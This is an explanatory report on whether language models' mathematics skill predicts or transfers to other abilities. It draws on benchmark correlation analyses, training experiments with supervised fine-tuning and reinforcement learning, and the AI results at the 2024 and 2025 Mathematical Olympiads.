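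The difference also appears when Epoch AI calculates the index from the tests of a single field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well as expected of a 160 model on mathematics tests, but less well on others. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general index. These figures cannot be used to tell whether mathematics is advancing faster than other fields, because Epoch AI scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

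Two rougher analyses also partly separate mathematics from agentic work. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* groups tests on which the same models do well. It places competition mathematics with GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified with tests of office and command-line work, and FrontierMath in a mixed group of hard benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the index's single scale with four. FrontierMath falls mainly on a scale for scientific knowledge and reasoning, and long computer tasks fall on another. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced consistent scales only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last.

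These analyses rely heavily on data that Epoch AI collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate sets of tests would be. Still, they suggest that a high mathematics score predicts whether a model can answer hard science questions better than it predicts whether the model can finish a long piece of work.

### One ability or many paid-for ones?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes the model better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

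In AI, skill at one task has sometimes extended to others and sometimes not. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models' skill extended more broadly, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them good at language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough. But they might do this even if such training generalises well, since a company that sells to accountants will want to train its models on accounting either way. The two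 explanations could both be partly right, with some abilities shared and others requiring separate training.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the contingent explanation is right, progress in a field lasts only as long as someone funds it, and a breakthrough in mathematics gives no reason to expect one in law. If the deep explanation is right, the breakthrough could be an early result of an ability that will soon help in every field.

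To tell the explanations apart, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with general capability. A strong correlation would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than others, which could make models look more uneven than they are.

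Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this test when they adapted three tasks that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. That favours the deep explanation, although the tasks are famous and some of the models were newer than others. But Raven's matrices in picture form had a correlation of only 0.09. With ten models, the usual margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the first correlation and from about −0.6 to 0.7 for the second, so the picture puzzles may be a real exception or a fluke.

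### What a forecaster can infer

A correlation is easier to judge when restated as the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one that scores higher on one test also scores higher on another. The table shows these chances, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Rank correlation | Where it comes from | Chance that the obvious guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Epoch AI, tests in the same category | 80% |
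| 0.68 | Epoch AI, tests in different categories | 75% |
| 0.48 | Kearns, after removing model size | 67% |
| 0 | Unrelated tests | 50% |

If a new general-purpose model from a large developer scores well in mathematics, that is a good reason to expect high scores elsewhere. It is a weaker reason when comparing models released in the same month, because part of the link comes from newer models tending to score higher on all kinds of tests. Using several tests is better than relying on mathematics alone. When Zhu held back one of four benchmarks of practical work, such as professional tasks and banking procedures, a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores. Treating those eleven as measures of several abilities raised this only to 81%.

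This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, most of which came from developers trying to improve many abilities at once. A forecaster who applied the usual figure to a model trained heavily on mathematics alone would probably overestimate its ability in other fields. Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field.

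A model can also be better at other things than at mathematics. Anyone who judged the earlier Claude models by their mathematics would have underestimated their software engineering. A forecaster can guard against both overestimates and underestimates by comparing a model's mathematics index with its general index, but only after someone has tested the model in other fields.

Both explanations predict the high correlations that Epoch AI found, but how much a model trained only on mathematics would improve at other tasks depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. Training experiments can test this directly.

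## Does training a model on mathematics improve its reasoning elsewhere?

Training a model on mathematics alone often improves its reasoning in other fields, though by much less than it improves its mathematics. How much carries over depends on the training method, the model, and how the experimenters grade the answers. Some methods also make the model worse at simple tasks unrelated to mathematics.

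### Two ways to train on the same problems

Experimenters usually start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a large set of mathematics problems with known answers.

In SFT, the worked solutions usually come from a stronger model. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. SFT adjusts the model to reduce

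loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the solution and the p's are the probabilities that the model gave to each of them. Every token counts equally, so the model learns to copy the stronger model's phrasing and habits along with its mathematics.

For RL, most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks each final answer. As Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, explain, GRPO judges each attempt against the others in its group:

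advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, while a rule called clipping limits how far one update can go. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem because the scores are all the same.

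GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally, while SFT can teach it to write things it would never have written on its own.

### One model, 47,000 mathematics problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams), and on what they called non-reasoning tasks, such as following formatting instructions or answering questions about a passage. Of the 15 models for which they published detailed comparisons, all nine trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did worse on non-reasoning tasks than the models they came from, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better.

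Huan and colleagues concluded that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. This understates the transfer to reasoning, since 14 of the 15 models improved on the other reasoning tests. The survey's comparison is also biased in favor of RL over SFT. All six RL models started as base models, but seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose in training.

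Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with RL, with 16 attempts per problem. The other two were trained with SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, which can answer directly or write out long "thinking" first. Each of these two copies learned from one kind of solution, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers.

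| Test | Base model | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of 4) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Non-reasoning (average of 4) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

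The RL model improved on all 12 tests. The SFT model that learned from thinking improved almost as much in mathematics, but it got worse at coding and medical questions, and its non-reasoning score fell by more than half. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for the RL model on the four other reasoning tests, but its four scores actually average 51.0, which is still higher than that SFT model's 45.3.

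### How one planning test distorted the result

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each test, which is the change in score divided by the original score, and then average these gains within each group of tests. The index is

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means that scores elsewhere grew by the same proportion as mathematics scores, and a negative index means that scores elsewhere fell while mathematics scores improved.

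From the published scores, the RL model's average relative gain is 176% in mathematics and 148% in other reasoning, which gives an index of 83.9, but the paper reports 79.6. For the SFT model with thinking, the scores give an index of 85.7, but the paper reports 68.6. Calculated as the paper defines it, the index is therefore slightly higher for the SFT model than for the RL model, even though the RL model did better on three of the four tests.

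The cause is ACPBench, the planning test. The RL model's score on it rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 35% in science, 37% in coding and 7% in medicine. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the model's gain in other reasoning.

| Model | Index as printed | Recomputed | Recomputed without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
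| SFT, no thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The 741.5 also shows that a model can get a very large index by learning hardly any mathematics, because that makes the denominator small.

The base model's score of 10.7 probably understates its planning ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same model on the same benchmark. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would also normally earn more than 10.7, so the model may have written its answers in a form that the marking program could not read. This is a common problem with base models. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model got only 13% on a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, largely because it did not follow the answer template.

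Cheng and colleagues also repeated the RL and SFT training on problems from the same collection. The trained models' scores on the same four other reasoning tests give an index of about 20 for RL and about 2 for SFT. These are close to the figures without ACPBench, although one of the four mathematics tests was different.

However, an index of 15 or 20 makes the transfer look too small, because low starting scores inflate the relative gains in mathematics too. One mathematics score rose from 9.3 to 38.0, a relative gain of 309%. Percentage points are easier to interpret. Without ACPBench, Huan and colleagues' RL model gained 26 points in mathematics and 9.5 elsewhere, while the SFT model with thinking gained 22 and 0.9. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, with all four tests included, RL gained 12 points in mathematics and 6 elsewhere, while SFT gained 26 and 3. The gain elsewhere was therefore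 between a third and a half of the gain in mathematics with RL, and about a tenth or less with SFT.

### What a model loses

Huan and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of old skills during new training, by changing the model too much. They recorded the model's internal activity on each test before and after training, reduced it to two main dimensions, and measured how far its centre had moved. On mathematics tests, the centre moved by 8.5 units with reinforcement learning (RL) and by about 20 with SFT. They also measured how much next-token probabilities had changed. On an instruction-following test, the change was 0.019 with RL and 0.283 with SFT on solutions without thinking.

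The internal measurements don't fully explain the losses. On non-reasoning tasks, the centre moved by nearly the same amount in the RL model (36.9 units) and the SFT model with thinking (38.2 units), yet the RL model improved on those tasks while the SFT model got much worse.

Some of the losses may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model can learn to deliberate at length from mathematics and then do so on tasks where it doesn't help. Huan and colleagues asked two of their models to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both, though it left out the brackets that the request specified for the title. The SFT model deliberated repetitively about the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

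Long deliberation can sharply lower a model's score. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B scored 70.7 on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, with thinking turned off and 5.5 with it turned on. The parameters were the same both times, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. But long deliberation cannot fully explain low HaluEval scores, because the SFT model trained on solutions without thinking scored only 3.3.

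RL on mathematics can also make a model worse at other tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the Qwen model's score for following instructions from 66.2 to 59.6 and its score for using software tools from 30.9 to 22.7. Huan and colleagues, however, had found a slight improvement in following instructions. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained on the same problems as Qwen, often changed in the opposite direction, getting better at using tools and worse at planning and advanced science. But it improved only slightly in mathematics, so there was less improvement to transfer.

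Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. The solutions it was trained on came from a Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that these solutions suited a Qwen student better.

### Learning from one's own attempts

Unlike ordinary SFT, RL uses rewards and trains the model on text that the model itself wrote. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies the second difference as the important one. Training on a model's own attempts, or "on-policy" training, transferred well whether the signal came from rewards or supervised learning.

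*ROSS* (2026) supports this with a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After supervised training on selected parts of its own mathematics attempts, the model improved on every measured test outside mathematics. Training on its complete successful attempts produced even larger gains on the coding and instruction tests used to compare the two methods.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a method between imitation and RL. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solution, and a teacher model then assesses every token:

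signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

For each token the student writes, training makes that token more likely if the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write it, and less likely otherwise. This doesn't require anyone to check the answer. Li and colleagues found that problems the teacher never solved were as useful as problems it always solved, so the student must have been learning the teacher's way of working instead of its answers.

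Training on mathematics problems alone with this method brought students close to their teachers' level in coding. The method worked mainly when student and teacher came from the same base model, and a stronger teacher from a different base model could produce a weaker student. Students trained on coding or science problems also got better at mathematics.

These results are less encouraging for mathematics than they first appear, because the change in science scores came from the teacher. Both cases used mathematics problems for training. In one, the teacher was good at science and the student's science score rose, while in the other, the teacher was worse at science than the student and the student's score fell.

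### Long solutions and short ones

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics sometimes transfers to other kinds of reasoning. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used five mathematical and eight general benchmarks to compare several kinds of training, with some different tests for the strongest models.

One kind of mathematical training is continual pretraining, in which a model is trained further to predict text, much of it mathematical. DeepSeekMath improved on six of the eight general benchmarks compared with the coding model it was built from. Rho-Math improved on only four and lost nearly five points in advanced science.

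SFT on short solutions did worse. One model's score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, rose from 40.7 to 72.4, but its scores fell on six of the eight general benchmarks. Another model, trained to solve problems by writing short programs, also declined on six. (Zhou and colleagues report seven and eight declines in their text, but their table shows six for each.) Most of the declines were small. An earlier version of the study, *Math for AI*, reached a similar conclusion before the researchers added long solutions and RL, and warned that most readily available mathematics data would not improve reasoning elsewhere.

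Training on long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained further on just 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that include checking and reconsidering steps. It beat the original model on all six general tests. It scored 44.5 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, against the original's 26.4, and 73.1 on LogiQA, another logic test, against 65.4. Its answers to LogiQA questions were more than five times as long as the original's.

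To check whether length was the cause, Zhou and colleagues took the training problems for a similar model, s1.1, and had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions more briefly. The model scored 37.0 on ZebraLogic after training on the long solutions but only 21.1 after training on the short ones, which was worse than before training.

A model trained on 817 mathematics problems probably learned to spend longer on a question, try another approach and check the result, since it can't have learned much new logic from so few. These habits also help with logic puzzles. Students of mathematics seem to pick up particular habits of inference in a similar way. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and likewise found gains in most other reasoning, along with small losses on non-reasoning tasks. The two papers' findings on this model agree, even though their general conclusions about SFT sound opposed.

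*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) helps reconcile the conflicting findings. Training on long, checked solutions consistently improved performance in other fields, while training on poor solutions broadly harmed it. The choice of problems mattered surprisingly little. For strong models, training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, could improve coding and science, and could even work better than training on varied mathematics problems without written reasoning.

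Zhou and colleagues also tested models trained with RL on mathematics, and most of their scores in other fields rose or stayed about the same. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 54.8 to 63.9 on LogiQA and from 79.8 to 91.4 on a coding test, but did not improve in advanced science. One smaller model that had SFT before RL improved greatly in science, but its coding score fell from 64.0 to 50.6.

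### Shared methods matter more than shared subjects

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, asked what two problems must have in common for training a model on one to help it solve the other. They used problems in probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with solutions by two methods.

The first method is to find an invariant, something that never changes. Suppose someone writes the numbers from 1 to 10 on a board, then repeatedly erases two numbers and writes their sum. The last number must be 55, because each step leaves the total the same. The other method, double counting, is to count the same things in two ways. If nine people at a party each shook hands with exactly three others, counting by person would give 9 × 3 = 27. But every handshake involves two people, so the total must be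 even, which makes this impossible.

Each model trained on 450 problems of one kind and was then tested on another. Models scored higher after training on problems that shared the test problems' method but not their topic than after training on problems that shared the topic but not the method. This held in all 20 comparisons, with an average gap of 10.8 percentage points. With a second set of topics and methods, the gap was 14.3 points. Similar wording doesn't explain the advantage, because problems on the same topic were more alike in wording. For one Qwen model, training on the same topic with a different method lowered the score by 6.3 points on average.

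All of this was supervised fine-tuning within mathematics, and an AI model generated the problems. But if the same rule holds in other fields, training on mathematics should help with a legal or medical question only to the extent that mathematical methods suit that question.

Cheng and colleagues reached a compatible view of RL. They compared how a model solved 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their theory, a change of preference on a training problem spreads to other problems that the model represents similarly. For a single training problem, the rule is

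new share ∝ old share × (growth on the training problem)ᶜ

where c measures the similarity and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose RL raises the use of algebra on the training problem from 40% to 80%, and so lowers trial and error from 60% to 20%. On a new problem with c = 1, where the model had used each strategy half the time, algebra's weight becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and trial and error's becomes 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.17. The model now uses algebra 86% of the time. That helps if the new problem needs algebra, but if it needs trial and error, the chance of choosing the right strategy has fallen from 50% to 14%.

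The theory is greatly simplified, but it explains how the same training can help with one task and hurt another. It also fits the results when a model gets many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, RL raised the share of problems that the Qwen model solved in one attempt from 16% to 33%. But given 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the RL model only 83%. RL had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. On BoxNet, a task where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the success rate both with one attempt and with many.

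### Is mathematics special?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that training on mathematics mostly helped other subjects less than training on those subjects helped mathematics. We would expect the opposite if mathematics were an unusually good training ground for reasoning. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, then tested it on all four. The logic problems concern islanders who always tell the truth or always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

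| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Of the four kinds of training, mathematics helped least with science. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of mathematics, which almost any RL could bring out.

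Some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but the model started at about 10%. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still below chance. Much of its improvement could have come from learning to give an answer in the right form.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but 25.4% after further training on mathematics. When mathematics came first and science second, the score was 40.8%.

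### Rewards for nothing

Training can raise a model's math score even when the rewards are unrelated to whether its answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which random rewards raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME.

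One explanation is contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had already read the test problems and random rewards mostly helped it recall them. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

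Another explanation is that training under random rewards strengthens the model's existing tendencies, because clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. One of Qwen's tendencies is to work through mathematics in the style of computer code, which is effective. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly makes a model's output less varied. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family, so contamination may not explain all of the improvement, and researchers have not settled the question.

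This contamination matters for the transfer experiments because so many of them used Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of it in Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model that Huan and colleagues trained. Some of their model's gain on older mathematics problems may therefore be recall, which would not help with other tasks. But their RL model also improved from 9.3 to 38.0 on the 2025 AIME, where random rewards had done little for the earlier Qwen model, so most of that improvement probably came from the correct rewards.

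### From small models to the frontier

Nearly all these models have between 1.5 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models of 2026 are far more capable. Stronger models may show more transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that training on the same long solutions produced broad gains in strong models, while weaker ones gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. But frontier models can already lay out an answer and check their work. If small models gain mostly by learning those habits, frontier models have less to gain from them.

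More training will not necessarily bring a predictable amount of transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that scores roughly followed

score = R₀ + B × log(computation)

where R₀ and B are constants, so each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points. They fitted this curve to the first 200 steps of RL, along with a similar one that levels off, and continued to step 350. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. A developer could therefore forecast a model's mathematics from its training budget with some confidence, and still be wrong about what that training would do for its coding.

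Commercial developers also have no reason to train a model on mathematics alone. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, science and logic together, and compared it with separate models trained on one subject each. The mixed model scored slightly lower in mathematics (80% against 83%) but higher in science (40% against 38%) and logic (95% against 88%).

Yang and colleagues' results favour the "contingent" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together, in which developers train most abilities separately. Direct training on logic raised the logic score eight times as much as training on mathematics did. The "deep" explanation is also partly right, because long reasoning and self-checking carry over from one subject to another. But the tests of reasoning in these experiments consist almost entirely of questions with an answer key or programs that a computer can run. None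 measures whether training on mathematics helps with problems where checking the work requires judgement.

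## What did the Olympiad medals of 2024 and 2025 show?

The training experiments mostly used small models and tests with answer keys. At the IMO, leading AI developers tried their strongest systems on new problems, and experts marked full proofs. Systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal level in 2024 and general-purpose models reached gold a year later, so the contest also allows a comparison between the two kinds of system.

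### A geometry prover that adds points

Google DeepMind used two dedicated systems in 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for everything else.

AlphaGeometry combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules until it can derive nothing new. If it hasn't reached the goal, the language model adds a point to the figure and the engine runs again. In the common school proof that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, the added point is D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

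Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the first version on computer-generated theorems instead of human proofs. A program drew random figures, and the engine derived everything it could from each one. The program then traced each fact back to the points that its proof needed. Some of those points did not appear in the theorem, and from these the model learned which points are worth adding.

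The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 selected IMO geometry problems, compared with 14 for its symbolic engine alone. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that its successor solved 42 of 50 problems from 2000 to 2024. The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. OpenAI's general-purpose model o1 solved none, though it could attempt questions in law or medicine, which AlphaGeometry 2 could not take as input.

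According to Chervonyi and colleagues, geometry experts and IMO medallists saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. But simpler methods have since done surprisingly well on the same 30 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25, the same number as the first AlphaGeometry. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues solved 21 without a language model by combining standard deduction with an older method that turns a figure into algebraic equations. Unless the random search used a much better deduction engine, the first AlphaGeometry's language model was little better than random guessing at choosing which points to add.

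AlphaGeometry 2's notation can't express inequalities, three-dimensional problems or problems with an arbitrary number of points, which rules out 12% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000.

### A prover that learned by trial and error

AlphaProof writes formal proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it builds a proof from commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is to show that some prime number is larger than n. One tactic defines p as the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Two goals remain:

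1. p is prime. This holds because any smaller factor of p would also divide n! + 1.
2. p is larger than n. This holds because every number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides n! + 1.

AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into several goals, only the longest branch counts. If one goal needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the score from there is −5, not −8, so the scoring rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

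AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how many more steps the proof needs. A search program then explores the most promising branches first. The theorem provers of the 1950s also had too many possible steps to search exhaustively, but their programmers had to write the heuristics by hand, while AlphaProof learned its own.

AlphaProof learned mainly through reinforcement learning. A language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Even mistranslations were useful for training, since AlphaProof could disprove any that were false. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

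### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds by adding a point that created many pairs of similar triangles. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, taking two to three days on each, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. These included problem 6, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem.

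People first had to translate the problems into formal notation, as they had for the Robbins problem. Some problems require finding an answer and then proving it. For those, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, produced hundreds of guesses, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Unlike in the Robbins case, nobody gave the system an intermediate goal.

AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 divided opinion. The problem gives one property of a function and asks for a proof of another. A person would normally build up general facts about the function, such as that it never gives two inputs the same output. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, which was essentially a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers is like this. Epoch AI doubted that such "grind it out" reasoning would get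 far with most interesting mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the solutions, was more impressed and praised the system for finding a non-obvious construction.

The 2024 medal was weak evidence of general reasoning. Neither AlphaProof nor AlphaGeometry 2 could take a question in plain English, and AlphaProof was uneven even within mathematics. It eventually solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, where problems tend to need less background knowledge and more originality.

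### Gold in ordinary language

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. They read the official questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without other software.

The two companies prepared differently. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) say that Google DeepMind gave its model extra RL that could draw on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general tips for the IMO. OpenAI said that it had used only general-purpose techniques. But Noam Brown, one of the three researchers behind its result, said that the preceding months' work had included collecting and training on high-quality mathematics data,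 so not all of its training material was general. The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's results, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its proofs.

Both systems explored many lines of thought at once. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results directly with students' scores, because six students who could share ideas and submit only their best solution to each problem would do much better than one student working alone. His argument is a good reason not to rank the models among the contestants, but each still wrote five correct proofs.

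### What OpenAI's team inferred

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown appeared with his colleagues Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu. Asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei replied that this had not been the team's approach. They had tried to find better general reinforcement learning methods and hoped to use them in other fields.

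This is a claim about a common cause. If the same training method works for mathematics and for law, both can improve without any transfer from one to the other, so the transfer experiments in the last section can't refute the claim. The medal shows only that the method worked in mathematics, which isn't enough to confirm it.

The team's best argument for generality was that proofs are hard to verify. Earlier RL had relied on tasks where a program could check the answer, such as AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers. A proof runs to several pages and can take an expert hours to mark. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu compared this with everyday requests, where an answer may be mostly correct with a few errors, or correct but badly presented.

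Contributors to an online discussion, *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, questioned the comparison. One pointed out that a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by machine, which isn't true of an AI agent's conduct in the real world. Another thought "hard-to-verify" was reasonable if it meant only substantially harder than before. Proofs are harder to check than numerical answers, but experts who read the same proof nearly always come to agree about it. People who judge a school system or a sick-leave policy often disagree, so success with proofs is only a step towards such tasks.

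Wei also measured progress by how long a problem takes a person who is very good at mathematics.

| Problem | Approximate time for top humans |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.1 minutes |
| MATH (school competitions) | 1 minute |
| AIME | 10 minutes |
| IMO | 100 minutes |
| A research breakthrough | 1,500 hours |

The first four rows cover a thousandfold increase in human time, which models had managed in a few years. Research takes people about a thousand times longer than the IMO, a gap Wei found humbling. But human time is only a rough guide to what is difficult for machines, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. No publicly available model solved the 2025 contest problem that people found easiest.

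Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, urged caution in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on 21 July. Litt called the gold medal immensely impressive, but said it obviously did not make it clear that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis. Research takes months or years, and Litt thought AI was held back there by largely the same obstacles as in many other jobs. These included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He acknowledged that some or all of these might soon be solved. AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, but that does not show that they also overcame the obstacles in those other jobs.

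### Five manageable problems and one brutal one

Before the contest, Epoch AI argued that the colour of a medal would reveal little. The threshold for gold depends on how hard people find the problems, and a system could reach it by solving five of them through long, routine work. Epoch considered evidence of creative problem solving far more interesting, because it would suggest that a model could go beyond what it had seen in training.

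Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) then examined the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who gives harder problems higher numbers.

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Result for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
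| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

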